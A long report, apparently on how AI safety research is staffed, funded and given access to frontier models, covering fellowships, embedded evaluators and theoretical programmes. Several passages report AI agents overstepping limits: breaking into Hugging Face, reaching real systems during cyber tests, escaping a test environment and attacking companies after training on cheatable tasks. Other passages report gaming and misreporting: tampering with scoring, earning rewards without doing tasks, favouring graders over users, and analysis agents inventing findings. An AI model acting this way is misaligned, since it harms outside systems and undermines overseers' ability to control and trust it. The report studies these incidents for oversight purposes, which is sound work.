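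Kairos instead had an AI agent search for what past participants were doing, then checked each match by hand. It found about 80 people in full-time jobs at organisations it considers central to AI safety. This method avoids the bias of a voluntary survey, though it could miss people with little information online. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people had not taken part in any other programme.

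The most useful outside study is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together for short research projects. Arb surveyed and tracked participants, and estimated that 5% to 10% became researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. That works out to about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so a cheap programme can be worthwhile even if it changes few people's careers.

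### Would they have entered anyway?

A programme that accepts one applicant in seventeen will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, so measuring its effect requires knowing how the same people would have fared without it.

A training programme's success rate can overstate its effect, because some participants would have found jobs anyway. In an example from outside alignment research, a mentoring programme for people seeking technology jobs had more applicants than places and chose among them at random. Within four months, 42% of those it mentored had found a technology job, as had 29% of those it turned away. The mentoring therefore raised the share who found jobs by 13 percentage points, about a third of what the success rate alone would suggest.

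*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* asks for similar evidence about AI safety fellowships. It describes Chris Clay's dataset of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships. Clay had publicly asked what proportion of them would have entered the field anyway, and as far as the author knows, nobody has answered him. MATS says Coefficient has investigated it in detail, but Coefficient hasn't published the results. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a Coefficient staff member says the organisation's surveys suggest that past programmes had large and predictable effects on people now working in the field. Coefficient chose and paid for many of those programmes, so publishing the surveys would make the claim much more convincing.

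The obvious comparison is between people just above and just below the cut-off for admission. MATS has a suitable group, because 63 applicants in summer 2026 appeared on a mentor's list but got only a place on the waiting list. Suppose that two years later 75% of the 126 people with offers work in AI safety, and 55% of the 63 on the waiting list do. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

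1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/126 + 0.55 × 0.45/63) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points. One cohort could therefore reveal a large effect but would easily miss a small one. Several cohorts together would give a better answer, and nobody would have to lose a place for the sake of the study.

Some of the difference would still come from ability, since mentors preferred the people they admitted. Rejected applicants also often reapply. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If many people on the waiting list joined a later cohort, the comparison would make MATS look less effective than it is.

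Organisers of another programme objected more fundamentally to studying people near the cut-off. They run the programme mainly for the best few participants, who may achieve more than everyone else combined, and such a study would reveal little about them. But organisers can't always tell who will do best. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a review of a 2024 alignment course, found that a fifth of the strongest participants had looked borderline when they applied. BlueDot thought it had probably rejected some good people as well.

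Admitting applicants by lottery would give the clearest measure of the programme's effect. When this was suggested, MATS replied that mentors choose their own fellows, and that results take 6 to 18 months to appear in a field that may have little time. MATS also says it aims to get strong people into the field faster, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. This is a fair defence, since the field gains a year of work from anyone who starts a year early. But if speed is the aim, the 75% figure measures the wrong thing, and MATS should compare how soon admitted and rejected applicants find their first job in the field.

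Even a perfect trial would measure the benefit to the fellow, which can differ from the benefit to the field. Suppose an institute has one vacancy and two equally good candidates, and hires the one with MATS on her CV. Her hiring would count as a success in the trial, although the institute would have filled the job either way. The field grows only if the institute creates another job, or hires someone better or sooner. MATS may also save employers time by doing some of the selection for them, but a study that follows only the fellows wouldn't detect that.

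### What the field can absorb

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend well with its existing people and organisations. BlueDot's small grants show why limited absorptive capacity is a problem for large donors. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. At that average size, Coefficient would need to make more than 139,000 grants to spend what it expects to commit in 2026.

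Spending larger sums requires organisations that can hire and supervise people. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years and will use some of it to start new projects and help others start theirs. It had 3 employees in January 2026 and 12 by the time it announced the grant, and it aims for 18 by the end of the year. At least 15 of those 18 would then have been there for less than a year. Somebody has to train them while running programmes whose applications have doubled, and money solves that problem less easily than it solves a shortage of computers.

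EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, argues that the field has many ways to train people and far fewer ways to start organisations. It thinks founders are hard to find, but that more people would try if they could get a first grant quickly. Someone with a safe job may not want to spend months raising money for a $25,000 pilot.

Coefficient's behaviour also suggests that good founders are scarce. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders that lists projects it wants to exist and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on the stage. A donor has little reason to advertise for founders if enough good ones are already applying.

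Mentors are scarce as well. MATS doesn't pay them, and says that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. In winter 2024–25, it recruited fewer mentors than it had hoped and accepted only 77 fellows. By summer 2026, it had about 100 mentors and 120 places, its largest cohort up to then, but 63 people whom mentors had ranked still didn't get a place. Mentoring also takes senior researchers away from their own research. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors, which may let more people supervise well.

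Money is still short for some people, including some who apply for small grants. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and thinks it could spend several times more. Overall, though, the shortage of founders and managers now seems more serious than the shortage of funds, at least for work that large donors already favour. Kairos and EA Funds both have an interest in saying so, because Kairos trains such people and EA Funds is raising money for them. Coefficient's call for founders is better evidence, because Coefficient would have to fund them.

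Most efforts to fix this depend on the same donor. Coefficient funds MATS and Kairos, and gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. If one programme closed, its mentors and applicants could probably move to another within a few months. Moving would be much harder if Coefficient withdrew, because all three programmes would lose funding from it at once.

### Too many researchers?

*AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that most training programmes select and produce researchers, although the field needs people in other roles more. That leaves fewer people for advocacy and for running organisations, and employers for those roles in turn tend to favour former researchers. The author says that leaders of AI safety organisations broadly agree, but acknowledges that few people have thought much about the question.

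Kairos similarly said in April 2026 that the largest gap was in generalists, people who can manage projects and operations or build an organisation. It now helps run a residency for them. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes another placement, in which fellows work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient and investigate real grants. This may ease the shortage of grantmakers, but only after Coefficient's staff have spent time teaching the fellows.

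Pay gives some reason to doubt that generalists are scarcer than researchers, though it doesn't refute the claim. Kairos offers its senior staff at most $270,000 in the Bay Area, well below the lowest pay that Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers. If good managers were scarcer than researchers, one might expect employers to bid up their pay. But a charity can't raise salaries as easily as a company can, and Kairos competes mainly with other non-profits for people who care about the cause.

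Hiring experienced people from other fields might be a cheaper way to grow. Someone who has run a 50-person laboratory already knows how to manage researchers but needs to learn about alignment, while a typical new MATS graduate knows about alignment but needs to learn how to manage. Yet *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* identifies hardly any entry routes designed for people in mid-career. The closest was a first-time workshop that might not run again. The paper suggests seeking out accomplished people and inviting them to events, because they are unlikely to apply to a fellowship on their own.

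Experienced professionals can struggle to enter AI safety even when they try. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 who had made serious efforts to enter the field, and with 7 people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The sample is too small to show how often good managers fail to get in, but it suggests that employers who complain of a shortage should reconsider the people they have turned away.

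## What do researchers outside the AI companies need from them?

Researchers outside the AI companies need access to models and enough computing power to experiment on them. Models with public weights meet much of this need, and nobody can take one back once researchers have downloaded it. But only the companies can show outsiders their unreleased models, their training records and how they use AI internally. Several did so in 2026, on terms they largely set themselves.

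### Levels of access

A researcher can have one kind of access without another. Someone who downloads a model gets its weights but usually not its training data, and an investigator inside a company might read the training records without having access to the weights.

| What the researcher can use | A question this can answer | A question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid queries to a released model | How often does the model tamper with tests when it writes code? | Does it behave well only when it recognises a test? |
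| Fine-tuning through the company's service | Does training on insecure code spoil its other answers? | What changed inside the model? |
| The model's full written reasoning | Did it know that an action was forbidden? | Did the reasoning leave out something important? |
| Weights | Does strengthening one pattern of internal activity make it more honest? | Which part of its training produced that pattern? |
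| Training records and earlier versions | When did it start to cheat, and on which tasks? | Would the company notice if it cheated at work? |
| Staff and monitoring systems | Do the company's monitors cover every internal use? | Would another company's monitors do better? |

Many models produce written reasoning as they work through a task, before they answer. Companies often show customers only a summary of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning. METR used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

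Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model doesn't examine. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

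Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the deeper kind of evaluation itself. Access alone also doesn't ensure that testers will find a problem. Anthropic had every kind of access in the table, but it has admitted that its own checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in incidents in 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate at its offices. They published the terms and their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which may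 be the most useful questions for alignment research.

METR had already described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder. It got some of this at OpenAI:

| What METR wanted | What it got |
| --- | --- |
| To run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
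| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data | Nothing, because training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the internal model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the behaviour would happen again under slightly different conditions.

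The investigation also depended on which transcripts OpenAI chose to share. The original plan was for a two-day visit, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about five times the original number. METR revised its report considerably as a result.

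OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR could describe the agreement and say whether important material was missing. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one.

METR took no payment, but it admitted that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it worried that companies might stop inviting investigators after serious incidents, and that this worry affected some of its decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Its candour is admirable, but any investigator who needs an invitation has the same reason to go easy on the company, and most readers would never know if that had influenced a report.

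### Anthropic's pause in outside testing

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the failure partly to an outside tester's environment, which was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own.

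By 31 August it had allowed the external evaluations to resume under new conditions. Testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to isolating the test environment, checking that each task can be solved, telling the model what is off limits, and monitoring each run so that they can stop it if necessary. Customers who use the ordinary, safeguarded models don't have to do any of this.

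The pause was reasonable, since tests meant to measure a danger had caused harm. But evaluators whose environments were secure had to stop too. The new conditions will be easier for a government institute to meet than for a doctoral student, because continuous monitoring takes engineers and computing power. Anthropic could impose these conditions because it controlled the models, though it plans to revise them in consultation with its partners.

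### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon made the same pledge for OpenAI. Both companies also promised the evaluators editorial independence. As of 5 October, however, both were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

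Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

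NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the arrangements. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes other details of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
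| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and earlier versions, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

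Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm. If the records don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes a problem that nobody wrote down harder to report.

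Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. On the published terms he is right, because an employee who needed clearance to talk to most colleagues would struggle to do the job.

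The other arrangements vary widely. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so it is more like a contractor than an independent critic. At Anthropic, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has narrower access than METR and needs approval to publish.

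Anthropic will also pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

Formal access is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

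The companies agreed to all this voluntarily. The White House accord they signed in September also commits them to outside evaluators or auditors, but it has no legal force. A company that dislikes the first reports could therefore choose other evaluators next time, or offer them less.

### Alignment work inside the companies

OpenAI argues that companies are unusually well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It accepts that they have no such advantage in many other kinds of work, and thinks outsiders are especially needed to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit a company's plans.

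An experiment that Anthropic published in August shows what insiders can do. Its researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 training tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of a test environment, attacked companies and tampered with how it was scored. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better in the cybersecurity simulations.

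The comparison of the model before and after is good evidence that training on these tasks caused the change. But the model trained only on defective tasks, whereas Anthropic had flagged just over 10% of its normal training environments for various faults. The experiment therefore shows that such faults can produce dangerous behaviour, but not how much of it they produce in ordinary training. Outsiders could run a similar experiment with their own tasks, but they wouldn't know whether these resembled the ones companies use.

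Insiders can also act on what they find. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. They threw away three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. An outsider who found the same fault after the model's release could only have reported it.

A job at a company doesn't guarantee these advantages. According to Transformer, some employees report having little more access than academics. A company can also disband a team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in 2024.

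Employees usually need approval to publish. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered more freedom but thought it would be harder to stay insulated from commercial pressure now.

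Transformer's article contains no response from OpenAI to these accounts. The companies do publish embarrassing results, which is some evidence on the other side. Apollo and OpenAI jointly reported that, as one kind of training progressed, models could increasingly favour what their graders wanted over what users had asked for. Anthropic has admitted that its reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about some faulty training tasks.

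A few such examples can't show that the review process is fair. Suppose a company's researchers write ten reassuring papers and ten worrying ones, and the reviewers approve nine of the reassuring papers and five of the worrying ones. Every published paper may be accurate, but nearly two-thirds of them are reassuring. To detect this, outsiders would need to know what the company had held back.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

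Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For much alignment research, that delay hardly matters. The steering experiment on emergent misalignment used Llama-3.3-70B, which was far from the most capable model available by 2026. Other researchers can still download the same weights, repeat the experiment and look for mistakes. But a closed model may become unavailable, as the main model in the Hugging Face incident did.

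The lag measures ability, and two equally able models may have learned very different behaviors in training. Any comparison of public models also leaves out those that companies keep for themselves. Most of the Hugging Face attack was carried out by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so investigators could not have learned why it acted as it did by studying an open model.

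Open-weight models suit questions about how language models work in general, such as why narrow training can have broad effects. Researchers can't use them to find out whether a particular company's training rewards cheating or whether its monitors would catch a misbehaving agent. Researchers also depend on developers to keep releasing them. If developers stopped, the existing models would remain available but would become less and less like the systems that matter most.

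### Who can afford the computing

Many experiments on open models are cheap enough for a small grant. Suppose a researcher rents eight processors at $3 an hour each and fine-tunes a 70-billion-weight model for five hours. Each run costs $120. A paper that needs 200 runs, to compare datasets and check that the results weren't luck, costs $24,000. That is twice the computing allowance that MATS gave each fellow in summer 2026, but half of what a technical fellow can get in winter 2027.

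Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. Answering some alignment questions requires repeating at least part of that training. For example, METR would like investigators of serious incidents to remove particular data, train the model again and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. Hardly anyone except the company could pay to do this at full scale, even if the company handed over all the data.

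Public and donated computing, such as the Alignment Project's, helps with the cheaper experiments. Nvidia's October 2026 commitment to British researchers averages $50 million a year by the company's valuation. That is enough for about 2,000 projects of the size above, although much of it will probably go to other subjects. Researchers can run any open-weight model on donated processors, but the processors don't provide access to closed models.

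### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now do some of the work that alignment groups used to need more staff to do. In the Hugging Face investigation, many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

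The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the incident, so METR couldn't rule out that its assistants were misleading it, though it found no specific case of this.

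METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run its experiments and these agents. If all three investigators were on site for the full six days and each earned $500,000 a year, the top of the range Anthropic advertised, their pay for that time would be about $36,000, not counting time they spent writing elsewhere. The credits would then be worth about eleven times as much as their pay.

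Automation let three people do work that would otherwise have needed a much larger team, but it made them more dependent on the company they were investigating. OpenAI supplied the model, paid for its use, and switched off safety filters that had been blocking the analysis. At METR's request, it also raised the limit on METR's queries from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR could reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model on the company's premises, which would keep the transcripts confidential. But a weaker model would probably make more mistakes, and METR would still need the company to provide the transcripts and the computers.

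## Does theoretical work need less support than experiments?

Theoretical alignment work needs much less equipment than experiments do, and some people have done it without a grant. But theorists still need colleagues who can improve their ideas and readers who can judge them. Few people can do either, so losing one employer or forum may do more harm to theory than to experimental work.

Theory can do without some of the support that experiments need. A proof needs no large model, and any competent reader can check it, as with the off-switch inequality. No company can withdraw access to a proof, and a new model doesn't make it obsolete. But somebody still has to choose the definitions, notice that the question matters, and persuade others to read the answer. Three pieces of theory show how much help this took.

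### Updateless decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose. Alignment researchers care about it partly because there may be many identical copies of an AI system, and others may be able to predict its choices from its code.

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called counterfactual mugging on LessWrong. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now gains you nothing, so an agent following either of the two most common decision theories refuses. Yet LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. An AI system that disagrees with the choices it will make later has a reason to rewrite itself,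 which could be dangerous.

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, posted a solution that August. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats a choice as the output of a program, and a good predictor's forecast also depends on that output. Suppose you start with $100 and the predictor is never wrong. A program that pays has an expected balance of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, while one that refuses has $100. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, paying yields $50 + $5,000*p* and refusing yields $5,100 − $5,000*p*. Paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.505, which is just above chance.

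McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the general rule as a formula. Let *f* be a complete plan that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. The expected value of the plan is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where the sum covers every possible history *E*, *U*(*E*) is how good that history is, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows the plan. The agent finds the best plan before looking at any evidence, and then carries it out. This version includes a correction that Dai made in February 2010, because his original rule chose each action separately.

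Dai needed no laboratory, but he had other people to discuss his ideas with. He had been posting to email lists since 1994, and Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* traces a forerunner of the theory to one of his messages from 1999. A week after the LessWrong post, Gary Drescher, who had written a book on related questions, proposed a rival theory in a comment. In 2010 Drescher devised a new test problem for such theories and sent it to a private email list. It didn't become public until 13 months later.

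Outsiders struggled to join in. An early commenter on Dai's post complained that people kept referring to a theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky hadn't published. Dai had written his post partly because he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. Another critic thought the updateless approach was consistent almost by definition and gave too little guidance on how to choose a plan.

Academic philosophers had worked on similar ideas. In 1994 David Gauthier argued for choosing whole policies, and in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure much like Dai's. Unless Meacham had read Dai's LessWrong post, something similar would probably have appeared within a year or so even without the forum. The forum's larger contribution may have been to keep people working on the idea. A list of pages linking to Dai's post runs from 2009 to March 2026.

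Philosophers have had mixed views of the theory's descendants. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published one of them, functional decision theory, in 2017. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a journal that rejected it, set out his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One objection concerns a predictor that puts $1 million in a box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box, which contains $1,000. You can see what is in both boxes. Schwarz thinks you should take both, because you are certain to get $1,000 more than if you took only the first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people disposed to take only the first box nearly always end up with the million. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge the single choice or the disposition behind it.

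A related paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein did appear in the *Journal of Philosophy*. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied a version of Dai's idea to puzzles about an observer's place in the world. Dai's proposal reached academia mainly after people with institutional jobs had rewritten it.

### Logical induction

Dai's rule needs the probabilities *M*(*f*, *E*), and working them out can mean guessing the result of a calculation too long to finish. He assumed the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this and called the problem open. Standard probability theory doesn't solve it, because it assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, the definition of π determines whether a distant digit is 7, but someone who hasn't computed that digit still needs a sensible probability.

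MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, paid people to work on this. According to Rice's timeline, participants in a MIRI workshop were discussing it by September 2013, and in November 2014 MIRI opened its own forum for such research. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction* in September 2016.

They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. Each day a theorem prover may prove more statements, the market sets new prices, and a trader buys or sells shares. Let *Tᵢ*(φ) be the number of shares in statement φ that the trader buys on day *i*, with sales counted as negative, and let *Pᵢ*(φ) be the price. After *n* days the trader's net worth is

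Σ *Tᵢ*(φ) × (*W*(φ) − *Pᵢ*(φ)),

summed over all statements and days up to *n*. Here *W* is any assignment of true (1) and false (0) that fits what the prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if this amount can grow without limit while its possible losses stay above some fixed floor. The logical induction criterion is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market.

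For example, suppose a share that pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is 7 sells for 30 cents, and the same is true for one digit after another. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share in each of 1,000 claims collects $300 and pays out about $100. The trader could keep profiting forever by making bets small enough to cover any losses while waiting for proofs. In a market that satisfies the criterion, the price must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits better.

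The paper also describes an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, which proves that such a market is possible. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it guarantees good prices only in the long run. It also did not complete Dai's theory. Rice's list of topics still to be covered includes "progress or lack thereof" in combining decision theory with logical induction.

All five authors gave MIRI as their affiliation. Garrabrant had earlier worked on related problems as a doctoral student in Los Angeles, in a local study group that MIRI supported. The paper's cost is unknown. If each author spent six months on it, and a year of one researcher's time cost MIRI $100,000 including overheads, the total would have been $250,000. That is a small sum for a laboratory, but few employers in 2016 would have paid five people to define rational belief about unproved theorems.

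The paper also shows how much can depend on one qualified reader. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite doubts about its research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, citing among its reasons a very positive review of logical induction by a respected machine-learning researcher. A paper with no reader able to write that review would have had the same theorems and done less for MIRI's budget. (MIRI later turned from research to public advocacy.)

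### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI, has a newer theoretical programme. According to Transformer, Jacob Hilton now runs ARC, and METR began as an ARC project.

ARC wants to estimate the chance that a model will do something disastrous but too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a disaster requires two conditions inside the model, each of which occurs once in 10,000 cases. If they are unrelated, they coincide once in 100 million cases, and a million tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If the second holds half the time the first does, they coincide once in 20,000 cases, and a million tests would show about 50 failures.

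Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, proposed a way to reason about such cases. By default, treat two quantities *X* and *Y* as unrelated, so that

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*],

and revise the estimate whenever someone identifies a connection. Mathematicians often do this informally. The paper sets out properties that a general procedure should have and leaves open whether any procedure can tell valid connections from misleading ones.

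ARC later tested related methods on small language models. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would produce a very unlikely word. A method that searched for rare inputs did better than one that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat random testing. The experiments were cheap, but they required models whose internal activity the researchers could read.

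Others now work on ARC's questions too. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists a government-funded British project on "eliciting latent knowledge". This is ARC's name for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't check the answer.

| | Updateless decision theory | Logical induction | ARC's rare-event estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | No known grant for the 2009 post | MIRI salaries and workshops; total unknown | Salaries paid from donations; total unknown |
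| Time | Ten years after Dai's earliest known forerunner; hours unknown | Three years after the 2013 workshop; hours unknown | Two years from the 2022 paper to the experiments; hours unknown |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer | Small language models for the tests |
| Colleagues | Members of email lists and LessWrong | Five authors and workshop participants | A small research team |
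| Publication | LessWrong | Preprint, then a shorter conference paper | Preprints and a conference paper |
| Later uptake | Later decision theories, papers and an Oxford report | Helped MIRI win funding; no known use in a commercial AI system | Tests on small models; the main question is still open |

All three cases support the claim that theory needs little equipment. They took very different amounts of paid time, but none was the work of someone thinking alone.

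### What the size of a grant reveals

Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who studies corrigibility, manages the Corrigibility Research Fund for Lightcone Infrastructure. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he wrote that he started the fund because nearly all AI safety funding goes to other subjects, such as evaluations and interpretability.

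*Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* lists eight grants worth $132,000, or $16,500 on average. The smallest was $1,500 and the largest $35,000. More than 100 people had applied, asking for about $2.5 million in total.

These sums reflect what the fund could offer. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms (2026) says he set out to spend between $50,000 and $150,000 and suggested a ceiling of $35,000 per request. The median request was $25,000, and 21 applicants asked for close to the ceiling. If he had advertised grants of up to $350,000, some of the same people would surely have described larger projects.

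Most of the grants pay for experiments. The largest went to Ian Kahn, who is building a test of corrigibility and will train open-weight models to be more corrigible. Only one grant is clearly for formal mathematics. It gives $20,000 to Xuanyi Wang, a recent philosophy graduate in Beijing, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist at Princeton. They have eight weeks to define corrigibility and try to prove that it leads to properties such as accepting shutdown. They plan to check their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify each step.

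If both work full-time, the grant comes to $1,250 per person per week, or $65,000 a year. Similarly, the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) round paid Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research as he moved from theoretical computer science. Funders have therefore been able to support an independent theorist for about $60,000 to $65,000 a year, without providing an office or a supervisor, or promising a second year.

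Harms considered philosophical work and formal mathematics promising and would have liked more of both, but almost nobody proposed either. Even Ben Saudek, a student who had first approached him about purely theoretical work, applied for $3,000 to train a model. Harms approved the grant partly because he wanted Saudek to keep thinking about the theory. Applicants may assume that funders prefer experiments, or few people may be able to propose good theory.

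Jacob Tsimerman's new institute is on a different scale. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. That month he announced that he would join OpenAI, because he thought a laboratory was the best place for him to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. By September he had instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*.

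The $10 million grant that Coefficient Giving approved in 12 days was for this institute. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full semester begins in January 2027. MAISI is still looking for other donors, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, a German newspaper interview with Tsimerman.

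Coefficient's grant is 76 times the total of Harms's first round. If MAISI spent it all on one semester with 30 visitors, each would cost $333,000, or 20 times the average corrigibility grant. MAISI will probably make the money last longer, and it has to pay for staff and premises in an expensive region. Theorems are no harder to prove when a professor does the work in Berkeley, but Coefficient wanted to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and they already have good jobs and problems they enjoy.

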